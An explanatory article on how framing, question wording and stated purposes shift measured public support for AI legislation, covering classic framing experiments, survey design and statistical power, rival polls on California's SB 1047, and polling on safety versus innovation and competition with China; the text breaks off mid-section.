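# How the framing and naming of AI legislation affect public and legislative support

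## What framing is and how its effects are measured

Framing is the choice of words and emphasis in describing an issue. For example, supporters of a bill that makes companies test their AI systems before release can present it as a safety measure, while opponents can present it as a burden on business. The share of people who say they support the bill may depend on which description they hear. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these effects for more than four decades, mostly on subjects other than AI. Research on AI bills is recent, and most of it comes from the United States.

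A framing effect is a change in stated opinion caused by how someone describes an issue, when the policy itself stays the same. Suppose a pollster asks two groups of people about the same testing rule. In the group that hears it called "a rule to keep AI safe", 60% support it. In the group that hears it called "a rule for AI companies", 52% do. If the groups are otherwise alike and chance can't explain the gap, the 8-point difference is a framing effect.

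An equivalence frame is one of two logically identical wordings. "This medical AI gets 90 diagnoses in 100 right" and "this medical AI gets 10 diagnoses in 100 wrong" carry the same information, so anyone who responds differently to them is reacting only to the wording. An emphasis frame stresses one consideration over others, as when one senator defends an AI bill as protection for children and another attacks it as a threat to jobs. Emphasis frames are harder to interpret because the two senators may both be right but are giving different information. A listener who had never thought about the jobs has learned something and may reasonably change their mind. Arguments over real bills consist almost entirely of emphasis frames.

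A party cue is information about which party or politician supports or opposes a policy, such as a statement to respondents that a Republican governor has signed an AI bill. Like a frame, it does not change the bill's content, but it adds a fact about who supports the bill, and Democrats and Republicans may respond to that fact in opposite ways.

A short title is the official brief name of a bill or law, which its sponsors may choose with the public in mind. Preemption occurs when a federal law or rule stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

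### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known demonstration of an equivalence frame, based on university students' answers to short classroom questionnaires. One group of 152 students read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programs. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain program.

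A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under the certain program, 400 people would die. Under the gamble, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The certain program was the same one offered to the first group, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, but only 22% chose it, 50 percentage points fewer than in the first group.

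The expected number of survivors is 200 under every option (one third of 600), so neither program is better on average. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The reference point is 600 deaths when outcomes are described as lives saved, and no deaths when they are described as lives lost. Among gains, saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer to save 200 for certain. Among losses, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer to gamble. In prospect theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which strengthens both preferences by making a certain gain more attractive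 and a certain loss more repellent.

Another result in the article is closer to the choices legislators make. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts a person's chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine more when they read that it worked fully against one of two equally likely strains than when they read that it worked in half of all cases, though the protection is the same. An AI safety rule that covers only part of a danger can also be described in both ways, as partly reducing the overall risk or as eliminating one particular risk. The vaccine result suggests that the second description would sound better, though participants in that study weren't judging a law.

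These effects can disappear once people see the equivalence. In another experiment, 150 people made two choices between sums of money, one about gains and one about losses. Of them, 73% picked a pair of options that was strictly worse than a pair only 3% picked. This mistake depended on people treating each choice separately. When 86 other people saw each pair added up and shown side by side, all of them chose the better one.

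Wording in politics probably shifts support by much less than 50 points, because the participants were choosing between invented gambles with lives, and real bills rarely come with two logically identical descriptions. The disease reversal did appear among physicians and university faculty as well as students. The narrower finding that does carry over is that people can prefer one thing under one wording and its opposite under another, without noticing.

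### Competing frames and decay over time

Many early experiments on political framing showed each participant a single frame. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman pointed out that people seldom hear only one frame in politics, because the other side has one too. Their 2007 article *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* tested how people responded to different mixtures of strong and weak arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth. The strong arguments, which people in an earlier test had found persuasive, were about saving open space on one side and economic costs on the other. A strong argument on its own moved opinion, but strong arguments from both sides more or less cancelled out. Repeating a weak argument did little, and presenting a weak argument against a strong one could push people further towards the side with the strong argument.

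*Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), by the same two researchers, separated the competing arguments by days or weeks. It covered urban growth again, along with the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks. Most participants leaned towards whichever argument they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. But people who weighed each argument and formed a judgement as they read tended to keep their first opinion and discount what came later. If the same holds for AI bills, an argument that reaches the public in the week of a vote should have more effect than the same argument six months earlier, at least on people who are not following closely.

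*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behavior. The effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where frames competed.

By the usual statistical convention, a "small" effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation and a "medium" one about half. On a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, the standard deviation is 50 points, so a small effect would be about 10 points and a medium one about 25. These figures are only a rough guide because many framing experiments use rating scales instead. Still, a 5-point change in support for a bill, which could matter a lot in a close fight, would be less than a "small" effect. The result on behavior also matters, because ticking "support" after reading a favorable description does not in itself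 make someone more likely to phone a legislator or change a vote.

Experiments can also understate or overstate a frame's effect. If the frame has already influenced both groups through the news, the experiment will find little difference between them. A measurement taken a minute after reading overstates the effect when attitudes shift easily and soon shift back. Studies of AI policy are probably prone to both errors, because warnings about AI are common in the news and few people are likely to have firm views on a particular bill.

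### Polls, survey experiments and conjoint experiments

In an ordinary poll, everyone answers the same question. The results can be used to estimate how many people would give each answer and to compare groups, such as older and younger respondents. They cannot show how the same people would have answered a different question.

Comparing two polls doesn't isolate the effect of wording. One pollster might find 75% support for "AI safety standards" in March, and another 60% for "federal regulation of AI companies" in May. The polls would also differ in their dates, how they found respondents, which questions they asked earlier, and perhaps whether they used the telephone or a website. Any of these differences could account for some of the 15 points, and there is no way to work out how much.

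A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents in the same survey to read different wordings or information, then compares the groups' answers. Each respondent answers only one version, so researchers can't observe how the wording affects any one person, but they can estimate its average effect. Random assignment gives the groups about the same mix of ages, parties and education levels, and of characteristics nobody measured. Each group's average answer is therefore a fair estimate of how the whole sample would have answered that version on average, and the difference between the two averages estimates the average effect of the wording. Without random assignment, the groups may have already disagreed before reading the different versions.

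Random assignment shows that the difference between two texts caused the difference in answers, but if the texts differ in more than one way, it does not show which change was responsible. If version B has a new title and also mentions a cost to taxpayers, the experiment is sound, but it cannot separate the effect of the title from the effect of mentioning the cost.

A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment in which people compare proposals whose features vary at random. A respondent might see two AI bills side by side, each with a randomly drawn title, sponsor, penalty and list of companies that must comply, and pick one. This repeats with new bills for several rounds. To measure a sponsor's effect, the researcher compares how often people picked bills with that sponsor and bills with another. Because the computer draws each feature separately, the two sets of bills have similar mixes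 of the other features on average.

The attraction is that one sample can test many features at once. There are two things to watch for when reading the results:

- Some of the features change the policy. A bill with a larger fine is a different law, so a preference for it is not a framing effect. Only features such as the title or the stated purpose are frames, and the sponsor is a party cue.
- People are choosing between two bills, and may dislike both. A title that wins 55% of these contests does not have 55% support.

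### How many people an experiment needs

Many effects of wording are small enough for chance to hide or imitate them. Take a survey of 1,000 people, split at random into two groups of 500, with support near 50% in each. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 6 points either way. So if 52% of one group and 47% of the other support a bill, the 5-point gap is compatible with an effect of 11 points and also with no effect at all. The margin of error that news stories print for a poll of 1,000 people is about 3 points. That figure applies to the whole sample, and the margin on a difference between its two halves is twice as large.

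Planning an experiment means asking the question the other way round. Power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a true effect of 5 points near 50% support, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570,

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. That makes more than 3,100 people for a comparison of just two wordings. The effect enters the formula squared, so detecting one of 2.5 points takes four times as many. It also takes about four times as many to detect a 5-point difference between the effect on Democrats and the effect on Republicans, if each makes up half the sample. All these figures assume simple random samples. Most pollsters weight their respondents to match the population, which usually widens the margins.

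An experiment with only 500 people per group has about a 35% chance of detecting a real 5-point effect, so "no significant difference" in a study of this size is weak evidence that the wording makes no difference. Studies of this size that do detect the effect will overstate it, because a gap has to exceed 6 points to count as significant. The disease problem experiment avoided both limitations because its effect was so large. With about 150 people in each group, the margin of error was roughly 10 points and the difference was 50.

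### The baseline: high support, little knowledge

Framing acts on opinions that people already hold, even if loosely. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) reviewed earlier research and described public support for regulating AI as "generally high but conditional". Support tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions. People have limited knowledge of actual measures, even prominent ones such as the European Union's AI Act.

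Their own data come from an ordinary poll of 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over, which the polling company FORSA conducted by telephone in June 2023 for the federal government's press office. Interviewers asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, whether people had heard of the EU's planned regulation, and whether they thought it was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. People who took an interest in AI and looked for information about it were the most likely to have heard of the regulation. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on what people thought of the EU's rules, and also on their politics.

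Everyone in that poll heard the same questions, so these are associations, not effects. Cremaschi and colleagues analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers depend on which others, and fixed some of the directions beforehand. They allowed attitudes to regulation to depend on a person's exposure to information about AI, but not the reverse. The data would fit equally well if people who already wanted regulation went looking for information because of it. The poll is also German and predates the final AI Act of 2024, so its percentages would be a poor guide to American opinion on an American bill.

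The combination of broad approval and little knowledge matters more for framing than any single percentage, because people who like the idea of rules but know nothing about a particular bill have little to judge it by except its description. A yes-or-no question about "legal requirements" also leaves out costs and alternatives. The same review notes that some people support legal restrictions in principle but find the actual efforts inadequate or excessive.

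## How question wording changes measured support

A poll question describes a bill, sets the answers people can choose from, and may include arguments about the bill. Many polls on AI policy come from organizations that want a particular result and write the questions themselves.

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that polls the public and argues for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), shows support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranging from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The institute called the questions "framings" and concluded that support persists across them.

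### Eight questions about oversight

The full wording is in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Five of the questions were forced choices between stated alternatives, with a "not sure" option. The other three asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, with guardrails against extreme risks | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
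| A bill requiring companies to test the most powerful systems before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |
| More active government review of advanced models before release | No new review requirements, and help for companies to develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| A formal government review before wide release | Rely mostly on companies' own tests | 68% | 20% |
| Companies must submit models for review | Companies may submit models if they choose | 65% | 22% |
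| A formal safety review process, under a possible executive order | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government sets safety standards and checks them | Companies set and check their own | 62% | 24% |
| Government experts test models for national security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% |

The rows describe different policies, so the 19-point range is not a framing effect. In the second row, the law requires companies to run the tests, while in the last row government experts run them in cooperation with the companies. A person who distrusts the government could reasonably support required company testing and oppose testing by government experts. Among Democrats, 72% supported required company testing and 56% supported testing by government experts, perhaps because a Republican administration would be in charge of the experts. Among Republicans, support was 72% and 65%.

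The two questions about a formal review before release come closest to being the same question in different words. In one, respondents faced a forced choice that compared the review to the approval of new drugs, and 68% chose the review. In the other, respondents were given an argument from each side and then asked whether they supported or opposed the review, and 65% supported it. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

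Everyone in the institute's survey answered all eight questions, although its method notes mention "split-sample experiments" and give the range across the questions as their result. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks the answers down by group, lists 1,006 or 1,007 respondents for each question. If the institute had split the sample in two, each version would have had about 500. There were therefore no randomly assigned groups to compare, and earlier questions may have influenced later answers.

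The question that produced 78% did not include the counterargument, although the institute writes that it attached it to its central questions and did so for most of the eight. The question's description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, but its description of no regulation mentioned no benefits, such as faster innovation. That imbalance probably accounts for some of the 78%.

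Oversight won by more than two to one in all eight of this pollster's questions, and a university survey that summer pointed in the same general direction. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026), 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### The alternative on offer

The institute's questions about data centers are a better test, because one option, a ban on companies building new data centers in the respondent's community, kept the same wording. When the alternative was to allow data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% the alternative. When the alternative was to allow them with "guardrails" on the AI systems, 38% chose the ban and 47% the alternative. Support for the ban fell by about the same amount among Democrats (63% to 44%) and Republicans (49% to 29%).

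All 1,007 people answered both questions, so at least 19% picked the ban in the first question but not the second. They need not have changed their minds, since anyone who likes regulated data centers best, a ban second and unregulated data centers least will choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. The description of the ban stayed the same and the alternative to it changed, although the AI Policy Institute's web page about the survey headed this result "The same ban, two framings".

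It is hard to tell which safeguard won people over, because one option combined guardrails that could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules and job protections such as retraining. Question order may also have affected the answers. In the published numbering, a question asking people to choose between regulated and unregulated data centers comes between the two questions about the ban, and 73% chose the regulated ones. If respondents saw the questions in that order, most had just endorsed the guardrails before seeing them again in the second question about the ban.

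Support changed even more for a proposal to ban building AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. The wording of the ban was almost identical in the two questions, and again everyone answered both. A campaigner could truthfully report either number as the share of voters who chose to ban more powerful AI.

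A similar dispute arose over a survey by the Democratic-leaning polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026). One question asked respondents to choose between help for American workers, even if that limited tech companies' profits, and incentives for tech companies, even if they eliminated jobs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that had its own agenda for helping displaced workers, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (ITIF, 2026) that the question assumes workers and companies can't both gain. The criticism is fair because respondents who wanted both had no answer to pick.

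ITIF was less fair when it attributed another result, the 64% who said that America is "rigged for the elite", to loaded language put to respondents beforehand. Blue Rose had also offered them the opposite view, that things are mostly fair and hard work pays off, and 26% chose it.

### Agree-or-disagree questions

The highest figures in the institute's survey, 82% to 86% agreement, came from three agree-or-disagree statements, including one about an "off switch" for the most powerful systems.

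Some people will agree with almost any statement, a tendency that survey researchers call acquiescence bias. One possible reason is that disagreeing feels like contradicting whoever wrote the questionnaire. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect in people is around 10%. Taking 10 points off the institute's figures would still leave large majorities, but other features of the questions also raised the figures. None of the three statements came with an opposing argument. One asserted that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and then asked whether Congress should address it, so anyone who doubted the risk but had nothing against Congress acting had no good answer.

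82% of voters agreed with the statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This policy is similar to the temporary ban, which got 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was guardrails. The two differ somewhat, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But the same voters gave all three answers in one survey, and the 82% agreement is weak evidence of how many would choose such a rule over a milder one.

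The problem may be worse because the institute used opt-in online panels, which people can sign up for themselves, often for a reward. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who oversees the center's survey methods, warned that such panels attract people who rush through surveys without answering truthfully and tend to pick positive answers such as "yes" or "approve". The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, which should reduce the effect but may not remove it.

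### Middle options

Leaving out a neutral answer pushes people to take a side. Some researchers prefer this because they believe a neutral option lets respondents avoid thinking. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment about AI-assisted writing, gives that reason for using a four-point scale with no midpoint. But the resulting percentages include people who have no real opinion.

When the Annenberg survey asked about a local data center, 61% were opposed, 14% were in favor and 25% chose the middle answer, "neither". The AI Policy Institute's survey asked people to choose between a ban and unregulated data centers, with no middle answer, and 22% chose "not sure". The two surveys also differed in their samples, dates and questions, so comparing them cannot show what effect the middle answer had. The Annenberg result does show that a quarter of the public may decline to take a side when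 a survey offers a middle answer.

### Information and arguments given beforehand

A pollster can also give people information before asking their opinion. The Rainey Center, a policy organization, reported in *Data Centers* (2026) that net support for data centers rose 31 points when voters were told that modern ones recycle their water. Net support is support minus opposition, so a rise of that size could come from about 16% of voters switching from opposition to support. In a poll by the climate advocacy group Climate Power (2026), net support was −16 points for data centers powered by fossil fuels and +25 for those powered by clean energy. That poll compared two kinds of data center rather than two descriptions of the same kind, and the result favors the group's cause.

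In a randomized experiment on 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulating AI (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*).

### The rival polls on California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. While the legislature was considering the bill, supporters and opponents each published a poll showing that the public agreed with them.

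The AI Policy Institute published several polls. According to *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (AI Policy Institute, 2024), the institute aims to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and wants politicians to "act aggressively" to regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, helped publicize the first of these polls in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

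The California Chamber of Commerce, which describes itself as the state's largest "broad-based business advocate to government" (CalChamber, 2026), opposed the bill. The firm Bold Decision conducted the Chamber's poll. Rosenblatt (2024) published the questions in a memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, that does not name the client. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported the Chamber's connection to the poll in The American Prospect.

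The questions from the institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and the Chamber's poll have little in common:

| | AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | Bold Decision for the Chamber, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests and creates liability for catastrophic harm if developers "did not take appropriate precautions" | Creates a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" |
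| Who must comply | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" |
| Penalty | Liability for catastrophic harm | Potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats" |
| Argument in favor | Future AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None |
| Argument against | Fearmongering, red tape, harm to innovation and small developers, companies leaving California | "Burdensome regulations" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California |
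| Answers available | Support, oppose, not sure | Five points from strongly support to strongly oppose, with "neutral" in the middle |
| Result | 59% support, 20% oppose, 22% not sure | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |

The Chamber also asked its question after a favorable introduction to AI. Respondents had just read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and 80% had said it was very or somewhat important for the state to lead the industry. The institute, by contrast, asked about the bill in its first question.

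Support differed by 31 points between the two polls, while chance would explain a gap of about 6 by the published margins of error. The "neutral" option doesn't explain the difference either, because among people who took a side, 75% supported the bill in the institute's poll and 38% in the Chamber's. The wording probably accounts for most of the gap, although the polls were also a month apart and one was limited to likely voters. Neither pollster gave half of its respondents the other side's question, so the effect can't be divided among the mentions of startups and bureaucrats, the missing argument and the jobs figures.

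The Chamber's spokesperson told Lovely that the question came directly from the bill's text on financial penalties. The bill did contain penalties, and at that time it would also have created a new state agency. But as Lovely pointed out, it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so "small startup companies" was a misleading description of who would have paid. Wiener replied that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring".

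The institute's wording was much more balanced, but it left out the new agency, which turned out to be the least popular of the eight parts of the bill that the institute asked about separately, with 53% support. The results also varied with the question. While 59% supported the bill, 52% thought Newsom should sign it and only 47% thought their legislators should vote for it, with 38% unsure. When the institute asked whether the bill was too aggressive, not aggressive enough or "just right", without offering "not sure", 60% chose "just right", which was an easy answer for people with no opinion.

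In September the institute wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a policy researcher skeptical of regulating AI. This version mentioned audits, a state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, and gave the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. Support was 62%, with 25% opposed. This is the best evidence that the institute's earlier results were not simply a product of its own wording. When the same poll listed prominent people and organizations on each side with their arguments, the lead was narrower, with 48% siding with the supporters and 33% with the critics.

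Other groups also polled on the bill. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (Economic Security Project Action, 2024) reports the result of a poll commissioned by one of the bill's official co-sponsors. A group of California universities with no declared position on the bill asked about it in a general election survey, which Hetrick summarized in *Poll* (2024). The institute conducted its second survey, *Poll* (AI Policy Institute, 2024), in early August, and The American Prospect reported the results of two other polls.

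| Date (2024) | Who commissioned or ran the poll | Position on the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety | Co-sponsor | 77% | – |
| July 9 | AI Policy Institute | Favors regulation | 59% | 20% |
| August 4–5 | AI Policy Institute | Favors regulation | 65% | 25% |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | Favors regulation | 70% | – |
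| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action (national sample) | Co-sponsor | 80% | – |
| September 13–14 | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | One in favor of regulation, one skeptical | 62% | 25% |
| September 12–25 | California universities | None declared | 57% | 15% |

The results match what each sponsor wanted. The co-sponsors' polling found the highest support, the Chamber's found the lowest, and the institute's fell in between. Sponsors can also choose which polls to publish, so the table may leave out results they disliked. The universities' 57% is probably the best single estimate of support among California voters, and it is much closer to the institute's numbers than to the Chamber's.

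### What to check before trusting a headline figure

- **Whether the poll exists.** In 2026 an organization called Median Strategies posted invented results from at least three states. According to AP's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, the mayor of Los Angeles cited one as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum.
- **The full question and the ones before it.** The Chamber promoted its SB 1047 result before publishing the wording. If a pollster won't release the questionnaire, there is little reason to rely on the number.
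- **What people could choose instead.** This includes the competing policy, and whether there was a "neutral" or "not sure" answer.
- **The numbers behind the summary.** In a press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), the institute claimed "majority support" for data centers with guardrails. The figure was 47%.
- **How many people answered each version.** If every version has the full sample, as in the institute's June 2026 survey, the poll was not a survey experiment.
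- **Who paid, and what they want.** A sponsor with a stake can still run a fair poll, but it helps to find another one by somebody without a stake.
- **How the pollster found people.** Kennedy notes that opt-in polls can come close to more rigorous ones on the opinions of all adults, but have produced errors about young adults. In the institute's June 2026 survey, the 65% of all voters who preferred required review therefore deserves more trust than the 50% among voters under 35.

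## Safety, innovation and competition with China as reasons for a law

Like the rival pollsters on SB 1047, the sponsors of a bill can influence what people think about before they judge it, for example by saying what the bill is for. Sponsors could present a rule that makes companies test frontier models before release as a way to protect people from harm, to win customers' trust in American products, or to keep dangerous technology away from China. The rule is the same in all three cases, so the stated purpose is an emphasis frame.

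A bill's stated purpose can affect support by bringing to mind one consideration, which people then use to judge the bill. Some of its effect may also come from what people infer about the parts of the bill they haven't read. Such inferences are reasonable, since a law "for safety" probably contains stricter rules than a law "for innovation".

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment that varied the purpose of AI rules. In December 2025, 14,239 adults took part in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks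 of AI in that area.

The proposals had only three features, and a computer drew one of two versions of each at random:

- **Purpose.** The regulation would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- **Who develops it.** Government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level.** National or international.

People picked one proposal from each pair and then rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

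Lundgren and Tallberg report their results as marginal means. A feature's marginal mean is the share of proposals with that feature that people chose, whatever else the proposals contained. Suppose people judge 10 pairs of proposals, and 10 of the 20 proposals are for safety and 10 are for innovation. In six pairs the purposes differ, and people choose the safety proposal in four of them. In two pairs both proposals are for safety, and in the other two both are for innovation, so people choose two more proposals of each kind. The marginal mean is then 60% for safety (4 + 2 = 6 out of 10) and 40% for innovation (2 + 2 = 4 out of 10).

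In the real experiment the gap was 12 points, which means about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation. This understates how often people chose safety when they had the option, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. In those pairs, safety proposals won exactly half the time by necessity. If p is the share choosing safety in the other pairs, then

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56%,

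and p is about 60%. When the two purposes competed directly, safety won roughly six times in ten.

That preference is clear but not overwhelming. It was about four times as large as the preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules. But the proposal listed first won 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as being for safety did. The computer listed safety first as often as innovation, so the order doesn't bias the result. Its effect does suggest that many people had weak preferences or weren't reading closely. About 39% failed an attention check that told them to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources, and the results were slightly stronger among those who passed. Innovation proposals got ratings above the midpoint on average, so people who preferred safety were not rejecting innovation.

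The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China. Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but a gap that large would appear about 7 times in 100 if they had no preference, and researchers usually require fewer than 5 to call a result statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more value on growth driven by technology. The Indian estimate is also noisy because some respondents were weighted at about 17 times the average to make up for a shortage of people with little education. Without weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China.

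People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. Social position mattered more than left-right ideology, which made little difference. The researchers compared 1,632 people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these. The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, a large difference given an overall gap of 12 points. That group also favored government authority over technology firms more strongly than the others. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Legislators and their staff probably resemble the first group in education and occupation, but the experiment did not study them separately.

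One weakness is that the safety label is more concrete than the innovation label. "People's safety against AI harms" mentions who benefits and what the danger is, while "technological innovation in AI" mentions no cures, wages or cheaper products. Lundgren and Tallberg wrote their introductory texts partly to make the benefits as concrete as the risks, but people saw the labels nine times and each introduction only once. "Regulation to strengthen innovation" may also sound odd to people who think of regulation as protection. An experiment comparing "protecting people from AI harms" with "finding new cures through AI" could produce a smaller or reversed gap.

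### When one purpose comes at the expense of another

Pollsters often tell respondents that safety would slow innovation, which the conjoint experiment did not do. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports a March 2025 question in which American voters chose between strict rules to make AI "safe and fair", even if innovation slowed, and fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risk increased. Strict rules won by 62% to 20%, with majorities among Republicans, independents and Democrats. The question is useful because it gave a drawback for each option.

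Gallup found a larger margin in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which focuses on American competitiveness in technology. Eighty percent of American adults wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. Part of the margin may come from the mention of data security, which people can want without having a view on dangerous AI, and part from the word "maintain", which suggests that the rules already exist.

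Among people who chose a side, about 76% chose safety in the Change Research poll and 90% in Gallup's, compared with roughly 60% in the conjoint experiment. The experiment covered seven countries, which explains some of the difference. A more important reason may be that both of the experiment's proposals were regulations, while the polls' options differed in how much regulation they involved as well as in purpose. Anyone who distrusts AI companies therefore had a reason to pick the stricter option in the polls, whether or not "safety" appealed to them.

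### Competition with China

In American politics, arguments for innovation often invoke competition with China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz notes that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make the country lose its lead. Change Research, where Swartz works, asked 2,702 registered voters about that trade-off in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans chose regulation than opposed it.

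The polling firm's earlier survey had also found that 65% of voters, including 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats, thought it was worth trying to preserve the lead over China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) similarly found that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. RAND concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. Its question did not mention any downside to winning. The result is therefore compatible with the Change Research finding, since many people want the lead but want strict rules more.

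A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI, to manage risks, and a rapid one, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten the rapid one. As Balara describes them, each option came with a benefit and no drawback. Together, these polls make it unlikely that most American voters put beating China first. But each pollster asked everyone the same question, so none of the polls can show whether mentioning China changed anyone's answer.

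#### The arms-race experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about China in one of the first large surveys of American opinion on AI. Their 2019 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI includes the results in a chapter, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All 2,000 respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read a short news article:

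- one urged heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior national security official;
- one warned that an arms race could raise the risk of catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk;
- one gave the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

Respondents then rated how much they agreed with two statements. One called for more investment in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other called for cooperation with China, even if the United States gave up some of its advantages. Many people agreed with both, and the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

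The articles about staying ahead of China and quoting Hawking had no detectable effect. The one quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment, by 27% according to the chapter, although GovAI called the effect slight in the summary of the same report. Both descriptions can be right if the 27% refers to the average score on an agreement scale. Respondents agreed only weakly on average, so a small drop would be a large fraction of the score.

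The experiment leaves open whether appeals to competition with China work. The control group had also just read about the billions China was spending, so the article on staying ahead may have added little. Each group had about 500 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The two articles about catastrophic war also quoted different people, so it is unclear whether the message or the person quoted made the difference. The statements were about military spending and cooperation, not safety rules for companies.

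#### Evidence since then

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, has since reported a result closer to the debate over legislation. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it. Limits were preferred by 66%, and 19% preferred allowing rapid development. When the poll asked again after raising the possibility of the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%.

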